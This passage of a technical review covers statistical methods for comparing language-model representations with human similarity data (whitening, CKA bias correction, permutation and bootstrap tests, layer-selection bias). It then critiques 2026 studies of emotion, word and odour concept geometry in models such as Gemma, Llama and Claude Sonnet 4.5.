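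Diedrichsen and colleagues correct this by whitening the entries, much as Mahalanobis distance whitens hidden states. If d is the list of the model's entries and h the list of people's, the whitened cosine is

whitened cosine = dᵀV⁻¹h / √((dᵀV⁻¹d) × (hᵀV⁻¹h))

where V has 1 on its diagonal, 0.25 for two entries that share a concept, and 0 elsewhere. Earlier simulations by the same group had found that ignoring these correlations led to 3–12% fewer correct choices between models than the best available method. In new simulations based on three brain-scanning experiments, whitening recovered much of this loss. The benefit grew with the number of conditions. In mouse brain recordings that Schütt and colleagues analysed, whitened scores were better on average, but the plain ones identified some brain regions more easily.

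Whitening probably matters less when the human data are pairwise ratings. People judge each pair separately, so an error in the joy–calm rating need not appear in the joy–anger rating. The model's matrix does have shared errors, but they are small with thousands of texts per concept. Whitening helps more when the human data are brain scans, where every distance comes from a noisy pattern, or when the model's concept means come from few texts. Diedrichsen and colleagues also show how to adjust V when the concepts have unequal errors. This would give less weight to the entries for a rare emotion, but it would not remove the bias in them.

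### Kernel alignment and the number of concepts

Many studies of neural networks use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of RSA. For each system, CKA subtracts the column averages from the table of concept means and computes the inner product of every pair of rows. Its value is the cosine between the two resulting matrices, including their diagonals. CKA is closely related to RSA. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that it equals the whitened cosine between plug-in squared Euclidean distances when the noise is independent and equal across conditions.

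CKA therefore inherits the noise bias. It can be severe when there are more dimensions than concepts. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other and have similar lengths, so their inner products form a matrix with large, similar values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Two such matrices look almost the same even if the vectors have nothing to do with each other. For n concepts and random, unrelated vectors of d₁ and d₂ dimensions, a formula from 2008 gives

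expected CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/d₁) × (1 + (n + 1)/d₂))

With 171 concepts and 4,096 dimensions in both systems, pure noise scores 0.96. The score falls to 0.78 if the second system has 300 dimensions, and to about 0.1 if it is a set of human norms for valence and arousal, which has only two. A researcher who compared a model with several human datasets could therefore find that one matched best only because it had the most dimensions.

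Kornblith and colleagues had published a correction by 2019, but uncorrected scores kept appearing. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, while the corrected version, which leaves out the products of each row with itself, stayed at zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the images did not lower the uncorrected scores for MEG. The corrected score was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for real fMRI data, but it showed no alignment with the MEG data. They recommend reporting shuffled and random controls with every score.

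This correction deals with having a limited number of stimuli but not with having a limited number of units, such as the neurons that an electrode array happens to reach. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the corrected score is then too low, by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

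where Q is the number of recorded units and γ is the participation ratio, the estimate of dimensionality described earlier. Two identical representations with 300 dimensions, each sampled with 200 units, would score about 0.40 instead of 1. Their own estimator also leaves out the products of each unit with itself, and in simulations it recovered the true value of 1. For language models this matters mainly on the human side, because researchers can read every number in a hidden state but only some of a brain's activity.

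The new estimator has a small remaining bias because CKA is a ratio. A later paper, *Centered Kernel Distance*, proves that no estimator can remove it completely when the units are a sample from a larger population. The proof uses a simple case. In one system, every unit responds with pattern A. In the other, each unit independently responds with A with probability p and with an unrelated pattern B otherwise. The true CKA is

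p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

The only part of the data that depends on p is the number of recorded units in the second system that respond with A, so an estimator can use nothing else. This number follows a binomial distribution, so the estimator's average is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so the estimator's average cannot equal it over any range of p. The squared Procrustes distance in the same example is 2 − 2√p, which is not a polynomial either, so no estimator's average can match it over a range of p.

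The centred kernel distance avoids the problem by dropping the ratio. It is the straight-line distance between the two matrices of inner products. In the example, its square is the polynomial 2(1 − p)². It also corresponds to a form of RSA based on squared Euclidean distances. However, it depends on the scale of both systems, and human ratings have no natural scale for comparison with a model's hidden states.

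The paper also gives a limit on the estimator's random error that depends on 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where M is the number of inputs and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units. With 171 concepts as inputs and hidden states of 4,096 and 3,072 units, the 1/M term makes up 91% of this sum. Comparing wider models would barely reduce the error, so adding concepts would help more.

### Chance, new people and new concepts

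Researchers use a permutation test to check whether a match between the two matrices could arise by chance. They repeatedly shuffle the concept labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recompute the score each time. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the original, that score at least as high as the original. Shuffling the individual entries would be wrong because entries that share a concept are not independent.

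A comparison of only four emotions provides weak evidence. Their labels can be ordered in 24 ways. The true order gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, but swapping joy with anger and calm with sadness gives 0.84. Two of the 24 orders reach at least 0.78, so the permutation test's p-value is 0.083. A textbook test that treats the six matrix entries as independent gives 0.034, which most researchers would report as significant.

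A significant match between the two matrices shows that the model and people share some information about the concepts, but it is weak evidence for any particular account of how the model organises them. Schütt and colleagues note that matrices from very different systems tend to be positively correlated, because physically similar stimuli are close together in nearly all of them. To support a particular account, researchers need to compare several models with each other and with the noise ceiling.

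A difference between two models should also hold for new people and new concepts. Bootstrapping estimates how much a score would vary if the study were repeated, by redrawing the data many times with replacement. To redraw concepts, a researcher draws 171 times from the original 171, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and rebuilds both matrices. Pairs made of two copies of the same concept have a distance of zero in both matrices and would inflate the score, so the researcher leaves them out.

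Redrawing people and concepts together seems the natural way to cover both, but it exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose the differences between people add a variance of 1 to the score, the differences between concepts add 4, and measurement noise adds 2. The true variance is 7. Redrawing only people gives 1 + 2 = 3, and redrawing only concepts gives 4 + 2 = 6, because the noise comes along each time. Redrawing both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues remove the surplus with

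corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from concepts) − variance from both

which gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. The full formula includes small adjustments for the numbers of people and concepts.

The method was checked on simulated data with known answers. In one simulation, two models predicted people's data equally well over a pool of 1,000 conditions, and each experiment used a smaller sample of them. With statistical tests that allowed only for differences between people, one model often wrongly came out as better. This error rate was meant to be 5%, but it rose with the number of people and reached 60% at 40 people. Adding people makes the result for one set of conditions more precise, so a model that happens to do well on that set looks reliably better. Tests that also resampled the conditions kept the error rate below 5%.

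The corrected bootstrap gave accurate estimates with at least 20 people and 40 conditions. It also worked on mouse brain recordings with at least 40 stimuli. With fewer conditions, redrawing the conditions overstated the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. With few people, redrawing the people understated the uncertainty, and Schütt and colleagues recommend a t-test across people if the aim is only to generalise to new people.

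Several emotion studies fall near or below these limits. Hollowell's norms covered 45 emotions and Choi and Weber's covered 17. Seventeen emotions make 136 pairs, but they are only 17 draws from the population of emotions. Resampling concepts also assumes that they resemble a random sample, which a hand-picked list of emotion words may not. Resampling them isn't needed when a study covers every case of interest, such as all five fingers of a hand. With language models, results also vary with the texts and the training run, which a bootstrap over people and concepts doesn't cover.

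### Choosing the measure by its result

A researcher comparing a model with people may try 40 layers, three ways of averaging tokens and four distance measures, then report the best of the 480 scores. That score is too high on average because picking the highest favours combinations that happened to do well on this sample of people and concepts. If 20 combinations all had a true score of 0.30, and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would average about 0.39. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the 480 combinations are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, but the best score is still biased upwards.

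The noise ceiling and the permutation test don't correct this if the researcher applies them only to the best-scoring result. In a valid permutation test, the researcher repeats the whole search for each shuffle and records the best score. Comparisons between models are also biased if one model has more layers to choose from. Wu and Khosla cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that adjusted for model width and the selection of layers. After that adjustment, the apparent tendency of larger models to agree more in their overall geometry largely disappeared, although agreement about nearest neighbours still grew.

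Schütt and colleagues treat the choice as part of the model. Their "selection model" consists of a set of candidate matrices, for example one per layer. It is tested by cross-validation:

1. Divide the concepts into groups, and the people too.
2. Set aside one group of concepts and one group of people.
3. Find the combination of layer, token averaging and measure that best matches the remaining people on the remaining concepts.
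4. Score that combination on the concepts and people set aside.
5. Repeat with the other groups and average the scores.

The held-out score estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, would do on new concepts and new people. Holding out people alone is not enough, because a layer could fit this particular list of words by luck. The noise ceiling has to come from the same held-out pairs as the score.

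The method uses the data less efficiently than an ordinary correlation because pairs that span two test groups never appear in a test. With 171 emotions in five groups, only 2,839 of the 14,535 pairs count towards the score. The score therefore depends on how the concepts are divided, and researchers should average over several divisions. Each test group needs at least three concepts, so the method needs at least six concepts in total. Schütt and colleagues use two groups for small sets, rising to five for 40 or more concepts, but they chose these numbers by rule of thumb.

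A researcher could avoid this problem by choosing the layer and measure without using the human data. They could pick the pair whose matrix repeats best across two sets of texts, as in the reliability test described earlier, and compare only that matrix with the human matrix. The most repeatable matrix may not be the most similar to human judgement, but its score needs no correction for the search. Reporting all 480 scores would also show readers whether the match depends on one lucky combination.

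## Emotion concepts: one question, several measures

In 2026 several teams tested whether language models arrange emotions as people do, using different measures of distance. Psychologists describe the human arrangement in two ways. In the older model, the circumplex, emotions lie around a circle with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. In the newer model they form a V, with neutral states at the point and arousal rising along both arms, because people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant states as more intense than neutral ones. The 2026 studies found both shapes, sometimes in the same dataset.

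### A map built from decoding accuracy

Choi and Weber used GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They gave each comment to a model along with a shuffled list of the labels and asked it to choose one. They kept only the comments that the model labelled correctly and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt. For every pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of a balanced sample and used its accuracy on the other 20% as the distance between the two. They used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a two-dimensional map for each layer. They rotated and rescaled each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings, then compared the fit with that of 2,000 versions with shuffled labels.

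| Model | Comments labelled correctly | Emotions with at least 100 correct comments | Layers that fit the human ratings significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4% | 20 | 36 of 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 16 | 17 of 32 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 21.3% | 21 | 34 of 80 |

In the maps, the emotions form a V, with joy, love and gratitude along one arm, sadness, anger and disgust along the other, and neutral near the point. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so significant results in 36 layers amount to far fewer than 36 independent confirmations. If some of the 17 labels with human ratings fell below the 100-comment threshold, the tests used fewer than 17 emotions.

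Keeping only correctly labelled comments probably raised the accuracies. Choi and Weber found that mislabelled comments lie closer to the boundary between the two emotions involved, and the selection removed these comments. The classifiers therefore had to separate only the clearest fifth or so of the data. This may partly explain why Gemma's average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer.

### How much of the map could be saturation

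Choi and Weber report a participation ratio of about 17 for Gemma's 20 emotions. They conclude that the emotion space is diffuse, with no clear low-dimensional structure, and attribute the spread to noise and variation unrelated to the task. They do not consider saturation, which would produce much the same spread, since the ratio would be 19 if all 190 pairs had the same accuracy.

Random error in the test sets accounts for most of the remaining gap. The rarer emotion in each pair limits the size of the test set, which ranges from about 40 comments for pairs with *realization* to about 480 for *amusement* and *neutral*. If every pair had a true accuracy of 0.95, the accuracies measured on test sets of these sizes would vary around 0.95 with a standard deviation of about 0.023, and the participation ratio would be about 18. With a true accuracy of 0.90, it would be about 17.4. A matrix that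 contains no information about emotions could therefore produce nearly the published figure.

Gemma's matrix is not empty, because an empty matrix would not fit the human ratings in 36 layers. But the participation ratio is weak evidence of how many dimensions the model uses, because accuracies this close to the ceiling would give a high ratio whether the emotions varied along two dimensions or fifteen.

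Saturation can also create the V. Suppose a model places an unpleasant, a neutral and a pleasant emotion on a straight line, with neighbours 4 standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy at telling two emotions apart is 0.977 for each neighbouring pair and nearly 1 for the outer pair, although the outer pair is twice as far apart. If these accuracies are used as distances, the three emotions form a triangle with an angle of about 62 degrees at the neutral emotion, so the straight line becomes a V. Statisticians call this distortion the horseshoe effect.

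A bent line would fit the human ratings on both axes, since people also rate extreme emotions as more arousing than neutral ones. A model that represented only valence could appear to represent arousal as well. Choi and Weber interpret the V as real curvature, citing as evidence that Isomap, which measures long distances by adding up short hops between neighbours, straightens the V and preserves neighbourhoods better on a one-dimensional map. Saturation would produce the same improvement, because it distorts short distances least. They also found a V in the brain recordings of 123 people who watched emotional film clips, but they built that map from decoding accuracies too.

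The published results cannot distinguish real curvature from saturation in the accuracies. Crossnobis distances on the same comments could, because they have no ceiling. If the V shrank towards a line when measured with these distances, the curvature would have come from saturation.

### Switching to cosine distance

Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with cosine distance between the concept means and reported significant alignment with the human ratings across all layers. They present this as a check that their conclusions do not depend on the measure. The result supports the conclusion that models arrange emotions partly by valence, but it changes the answer about where in the model this arrangement first appears.

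When measured by decoding accuracy, all of Mistral's last 14 layers showed alignment, but its early layers showed none. Choi and Weber inferred that the early layers do not yet contain coherent emotional structure, but cosine distance detects that structure from the start. The accuracy result shows only the depth at which a classifier trained on a limited number of comments begins to separate pairs well enough to rank them.

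A rough calculation shows how a classifier can miss structure in the early layers. Mistral's rarest usable emotion has 103 comments, about 82 of them for training. In 4,096 independent dimensions, a nearest-mean classifier trained on 82 comments per emotion would reach an accuracy of 0.52 for two emotions 1 standard deviation apart and 0.58 for two emotions 2 apart. With about 40 test comments, the random error is about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.06 difference between those accuracies. Cosine distance compares averages over a hundred or more comments, which cancels out much of the variation between individual comments.

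The early cosine structure may still come from vocabulary. Averages over early hidden states are close to averages over word vectors, and comments that express gratitude often contain "thanks". To measure how much structure the words alone provide, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, replaced the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B with the fixed vectors of the same tokens, before any layer had run. The first principal axis of the 171 emotions already had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. The matrix of emotion cosines from the fixed vectors had a similarity of 0.88 to the one from layer 31, and the similarity stayed close to that value for more than twenty layers. Arousal had a correlation of only 0.18 at the start and 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers seem to contribute much more to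 arousal than to valence.

Comment length is another possible explanation. Choi and Weber averaged over the whole prompt, including the instructions and the list of labels, which are nearly the same for every comment. This shared text makes up more of the average for short comments than for long ones. If angry comments tend to be longer than grateful ones, their means will differ for that reason at every layer. The shuffling test cannot detect this, because shuffling the emotion labels removes differences in length as well as differences in meaning.

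### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Many of these papers follow *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then recorded the same model's hidden states for those stories. Hollowell copied the rest of their procedure for Gemma, including the choice of layer and the removal of directions that explained half the variance in a set of emotionally neutral texts.

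Cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was high for fear and anxiety and negative for emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness. Principal component analysis gave the axes along which the vectors vary most. The first accounted for 26–27% of the variance and the second for 14–15%. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on the first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

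Principal components depend on the vectors' lengths, so the correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 describe Euclidean distances rather than cosines. The analysis gives the same axes as multidimensional scaling on the plug-in Euclidean distances. Noise bias has little effect here because every emotion has 1,200 stories. If the emotions vary by similar amounts, the bias adds the same variance to every axis, which lowers the first axis's share of the variance but does not change its direction.

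The variance shares imply a very different dimensionality from the accuracies. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the first three axes held 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The participation ratio for the 171 emotions is therefore at most 1 / (0.267² + 0.134² + 0.116²), or about 9.7, out of a possible 170. Choi and Weber's ratio was about 17 out of a possible 19. The two studies also differ in model size and texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance measure, but the gap is in the direction expected from saturation.

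### Removing neutral directions and dividing by noise

Projecting out neutral components resembles noise normalisation, since both reduce the influence of directions in which texts vary for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Suppose neutral texts vary along three directions, with variances of 6, 3 and 1. The first explains 60% of the total, so the 50% rule removes it and leaves the other two unchanged. The weights on squared differences are then 0, 1 and 1, whereas normalising by the same variances would give 1/6, 1/3 and 1.

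The projection avoids inverting a covariance matrix, so it never magnifies a direction that varies little in the sample. Dividing by the variation within emotions could shrink the valence axis, as in the earlier example. The projection is less likely to do this because it estimates the unwanted variation from neutral texts, which should differ little in pleasantness. But it doesn't remove differences between stories that neutral texts lack, such as plot or narrator. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary, and a direction just below it keeps its full weight.

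Hollowell reported the correlations with and without this step.

| Hidden states | Valence, raw | Valence, neutral directions removed | Arousal, raw | Arousal, neutral directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token vectors | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Layer 31 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The step helps a little at layer 31. For the fixed token vectors, it raises the valence correlation but lowers the arousal correlation. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without the step.

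Hollowell ran another test that changes the measure more thoroughly. For 723 documents outside the story set, Hollowell computed how strongly each token's hidden state pointed along each emotion vector, then correlated these values across tokens for each pair of emotions. The resulting matrix had a correlation of 0.907 with the matrix of cosines. Part of this agreement is automatic, since two nearly parallel vectors give similar values on any text. The new measure is itself a cosine, but one that gives more weight to directions in which hidden states vary more across tokens. The test therefore shows that the emotion matrix changes little under this reweighting, not that people feel or express the paired emotions together.

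### The first axis can hide valence

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* applied nearly the same procedure to two smaller models, but with only 9 stories per emotion instead of 1,200. That makes its noise bias about 130 times as large relative to the variation between stories. Nine stories also cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so topic differences may not cancel between emotions.

The two models showed opposite patterns across their layers. In Apertus-8B, the correlation between the first axis and valence was close to zero for the first half of the layers. On stories Apertus had written, it then rose from 0.08 at layer 17 to 0.62 at layer 20. In Gemma 4 E4B, on stories Gemma had written, the correlation reached 0.83 at layer 16, dropped to 0.14 at layer 17, and never again exceeded 0.21. But CKA between any two of Gemma's layers was at least 0.73, so the overall arrangement of the emotions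 changed much less. The paper concludes that Gemma's valence information survives the drop.

A correlation between valence and the first axis tests whether valence is the largest source of variation, which is narrower than testing whether the model represents valence at all. If another source of variation becomes larger than valence at layer 17, valence moves to the second or third axis and the correlation falls, even if the distances due to valence have not changed.

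The early layers of Apertus suggest that this other source could be an extreme activation at the first token, which many models have. From layer 2 to layer 8, the correlation stayed between 0.0151 and 0.0154 on one set of stories and between 0.0894 and 0.0895 on the other. Values this steady suggest that one fixed direction dominates the first axis in all these layers, and an extreme first-token activation would produce such a direction. The paper describes averaging over the tokens of each story and, unlike Sofroniew and colleagues, does not mention skipping any. The extreme activation would make up a larger share of the average in short stories than in long ones, so the first axis would mostly reflect story length. The paper does not test this explanation. Repeating the analysis without the first token would test it, and might show valence "emerging" at an earlier layer.

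Hollowell's finer sweep of all 46 layers in Gemma 2 27B shows a third pattern. The correlation for valence was about 0.5 in the early layers and rose to about 0.73 between layers 27 and 34. Arousal settled on the second axis only from layer 27 onward, and its correlation with that axis changed sign several times in earlier layers. Arousal also moved off the second axis when Hollowell computed the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated and arousal as not, even though the arousal correlation of 0.67 at layer 31 is close to the original 0.66.

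### Fitting axes to the ratings

Researchers can search for the valence and arousal directions directly instead of relying on the largest axes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, using GoEmotions, the dataset that Choi and Weber used. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token hidden states of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal axis of these 27 vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single axis exceeded 0.54 for arousal. They then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to combine several axes into one direction for valence and one for arousal, and the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.87.

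The fitted values are higher partly because the regression fitted the directions to those 27 ratings. The ratings also came from the model itself, although human ratings gave similar or better fits. A stricter test used 44,728 single words with human ratings. Projections onto the valence direction correlated with the human valence ratings at 0.71, but projections onto the arousal direction correlated with the arousal ratings at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. That is plausible, but overfitting to the 27 emotions would also make the correlation much weaker on new words.

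Their map shows a circle, whereas Choi and Weber found a V. They measured how circular it is by dividing the average distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The highest values were 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is fairly weak, at least in the Qwen models. The two studies also used different models and pooled tokens differently, so the change in shape cannot be attributed to the distance measure alone. Because the shape is so sensitive to the method, it is a poor basis for choosing between the two psychological models.

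### Decodable emotions with nearly equal cosines

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) shows how far decoding and raw cosine can disagree in one model. Keeman used two sets of texts covering the same eight emotions. The first has 80 texts that name or signal an emotion in explicit words, and the second has 96 short scenes that avoid such words, for example by describing a table set for two with one plate untouched. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, linear probes for the emotions had an AUC of 0.999 on the first set and 0.933 on the second. Probes trained on the first set and tested on the second still reached 0.81, so the model represents something about each emotion that the two kinds of text share.

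Across the two sets, hidden states for the same emotion had an average cosine similarity of 0.940, barely higher than the 0.938 for different emotions. Keeman used the hidden state at the end of a prompt that began with two worked examples, so the texts shared most of their context, and the large common component in the hidden states is unsurprising.

The two averages can be split into parts by assuming that each text's hidden state is the sum of three orthogonal components: one shared by all the texts, one for the text's emotion and one specific to the text. Under this assumption, the shared component makes up 93.8% of the squared length, the emotion component 0.2% and the text-specific component 6%. Removing the shared component would leave a cosine of about 0.03 between two single texts about the same emotion. Averaging 10 texts from one set and 12 from the other would raise it to about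 0.27, because the text-specific components partly cancel. A probe can find an emotion component this small because it learns which directions contain it, whereas cosine similarity weights all directions equally.

The gap between same-emotion and different-emotion cosines was larger in some models, reaching 0.107 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, but was slightly negative in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. Keeman also tested whether scenes about the same emotion but different topics were closer together than scenes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction, but Keeman estimated that they had only a 20–40% chance of detecting gaps as small as those observed.

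Whether opposite emotions have negative cosines also depends on the shared component. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model it tested. In SmolLM2, happy and sad had a cosine of 0.32, well below a baseline of about 0.81 for neutral factual sentences. The paper suggests that the positive cosines may hide a weak valence structure. Sofroniew and colleagues did find negative cosines for opposites, but they had subtracted the mean over 171 emotions. This guarantees that some pairs are negative, so the informative part of their result is that these pairs were opposites.

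### Agreement on valence and disagreement on the rest

Every study that looked for a valence axis found one, whether it used accuracy, cosine or Euclidean distance. The table compares the studies that correlated principal axes with ratings. The last two report results from their best layers, which somewhat inflates their correlations.

| Study | Model | Emotions rated | First axis with valence | Arousal |
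|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Gemma 4 E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Much of this agreement could come from vocabulary, since the fixed token vectors already contain part of the valence axis. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the structure particularly surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model applied to their stories might show a similar structure.

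Results for arousal vary with the texts, the layer and the list of emotions. Emotion structure can first appear anywhere from the input to the middle of the model, depending on whether the researcher uses cosine distance, a classifier or the first principal axis. Estimates of its dimensionality range from about two to almost the maximum possible.

The distances between particular pairs of emotions depend heavily on the procedure used to obtain them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares cosine matrices for 21 emotions in six model families. Among the five larger families, the rank correlations between matrices were 0.74–0.92. The matrix for the smallest model, the base version of Gemma 3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with that of every other model. This model's hidden states had an anisotropy score of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1, and Jeong treats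 its matrix as unreliable, not as evidence that the model organises emotions differently.

All of these matrices came from one procedure, in which the models read short passages about each emotion. Jeong also compared two versions of a procedure in which the model writes the emotional text itself. The versions differed in eight settings, including the number of samples, the layer and the token position. Within the same model, their matrices had rank correlations of only 0.02–0.03. Changing the procedure therefore changed the matrix far more than switching models did.

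Jeong's choice of layer also shows how centring can make a selection rule fail. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the average cosine between the 21 centred vectors was lowest, reasoning that the emotions are best separated there. But if centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/20 however they are arranged. The rule therefore responds mainly to differences in length and does not particularly favour layers where the emotions are well separated.

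Human data show a further difference that comparisons of concept means cannot detect. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asked 72 people and eight language models to imagine 270 everyday situations, each tied to one of 15 emotions, and to rate them on 17 scales such as pleasantness and effort. The paper represented each emotion as a cloud of points, one per situation, and compared clouds with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other.

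The emotions had a broadly similar low-dimensional arrangement in people and models. But in every model, different emotions were farther apart than in people, and situations within one emotion were more alike. Classifiers that used the ratings to distinguish pairs of emotions had an accuracy of 0.76 for people and 0.94–0.97 for the models. These accuracies correspond to distances of about 1.4 standard deviations for people and 3.1–3.8 for the models.

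Part of the gap within emotions could come from noise, since people disagree with one another and each situation had only about four raters. But noise also tends to increase the Wasserstein distance between different emotions, and that distance was smaller for people, so noise cannot explain the whole pattern. The paper also reports that its results hold after controlling for sampling noise.

These ratings come from the models' answers, and the hidden states may behave differently. If the same pattern holds in the hidden states, a model could order the distances between emotions as humans do but separate every pair two or three times as sharply, relative to the variation within each emotion. A rank correlation between matrices would not detect this difference. Detecting it would require human data on many situations per emotion rather than one rating per word.

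## Word and object concepts

The effect of changing the dissimilarity measure is easier to see for words and everyday objects than for emotions, because psychologists have collected ratings or choices for thousands of pairs of words or objects. Studies of emotions rely on a few dozen rated items.

### Two measures on the same hidden states

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B as a reverse dictionary. The prompt listed some descriptions with their words, then gave a new description, such as one of the moon, for the model to complete with the right word. For each concept, they took the hidden state from the second-to-last layer at the arrow symbol just before the answer. A description picks out one meaning, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as *bat*.

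They measured the similarity of two hidden states by cosine and by Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number in a hidden state with its rank within that state and then correlates the ranks. They compared both measures with two sets of human ratings. SimLex-999 measures how similar two concepts are, as distinct from how associated they are. For example, *coffee* and *cup* are associated but not similar. MTurk-771 mainly measures how related two words are. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings when the prompt contained 48 worked examples.

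| Measure on the hidden states | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MTurk-771 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that cosine captures similarity, while rank correlation captures both similarity and association. Their results support this only weakly. Rank correlation matched people's judgments better on both the similarity and relatedness sets, and cosine did only slightly worse on relatedness than on similarity. A simpler reading is that rank correlation is the better measure for these hidden states, probably because of outlier dimensions. A single huge value can dominate a cosine, but in a rank correlation it counts as only one rank among thousands. However, rank correlation depends on the choice of axes, so rotating all the hidden states would change it.

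The choice of measure affects how Llama 3 70B compares with older methods. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that predates large language models, scored 0.753 on the relatedness benchmark MTurk-771 with cosine and 0.745 with rank correlation. Llama 3 70B is clearly worse than FastText at relatedness under cosine but level with it under rank correlation. On similarity, Llama 3 70B scores higher than the older methods under either measure, since the best of them, BERT, reached only 0.581.

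Another of their findings also holds with either measure. As the prompt included more worked examples, the model's matrix for the objects in the THINGS database became stable. The matrix from 24 examples had a correlation of 0.970 with the matrix from 120 examples when they used rank correlation as the measure, and 0.962 when they used cosine.

Schiekiera and colleagues tested a different correction, mean-centring, on 5,000 nouns in eight models. They compared each model's hidden states with its own behaviour rather than with human judgments. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the two nouns most related to a given noun from 16 candidates, and 313 trials per noun covered the whole vocabulary. In a free-association task, it produced five associated words, 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if they drew similar responses.

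They then predicted the hidden-state cosines between unseen words from five other similarity scores: FastText, BERT, the average of the other seven models, and the two behavioural tasks. The table shows the share of variance explained with and without mean-centring.

| | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
| All five predictors, average over layers | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| All five predictors, best layer | 0.691 | 0.665 |
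| Gain from adding forced choice | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Gain from adding free association | 0.002 | about 0 |

Forced choice adds more than free association with or without centring, but its contribution is about five times as large after centring. The benefit of centring looks small at the best layer and three times larger on average across layers, so a researcher who reported only the best layer would see little reason to centre. Higher explained variance doesn't mean that centred cosines are closer to human judgments, because centring changes the quantity the regression predicts.

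The correlation between forced choice and the hidden states also depended on the context in which the model read each noun. The mean was 0.35 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the hidden states over 50 natural sentences, and 0.46 when they read them from the task's own instructions. The best layer was about 72% of the way up the model for the sentences and about 30% for the instructions.

Across all models, layers and contexts, centred cosines had an average correlation of 0.43 with the model's forced choices, even though those choices come from the model's own hidden states. A correlation of 0.4 between a model's cosines and human judgments could therefore reflect the limits of the measure or the task as much as any difference between the model's concepts and people's.

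### The human data can need a distance too

Some human datasets describe each item by a profile of ratings, so researchers must choose a distance to turn the profiles into a matrix. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) did this for smells in *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*. They used a 1985 dataset in which a panel of more than 100 people rated how well each of 146 descriptors fitted each odour, from 0 to 5. They asked GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Gemma 3 to score the similarity of every pair of odour names, and of every pair of descriptors, from 0 to 1, and used only these answers, not the models' hidden states.

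One study computed cosine, correlation and Euclidean distances between the human profiles and used a permutation test to compare each distance matrix with the models' scores. Cosine and correlation distances agreed with the models' scores, and more closely for larger models. For odour names, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.332 with the cosine distances. Euclidean distances showed no meaningful association with any model's scores.

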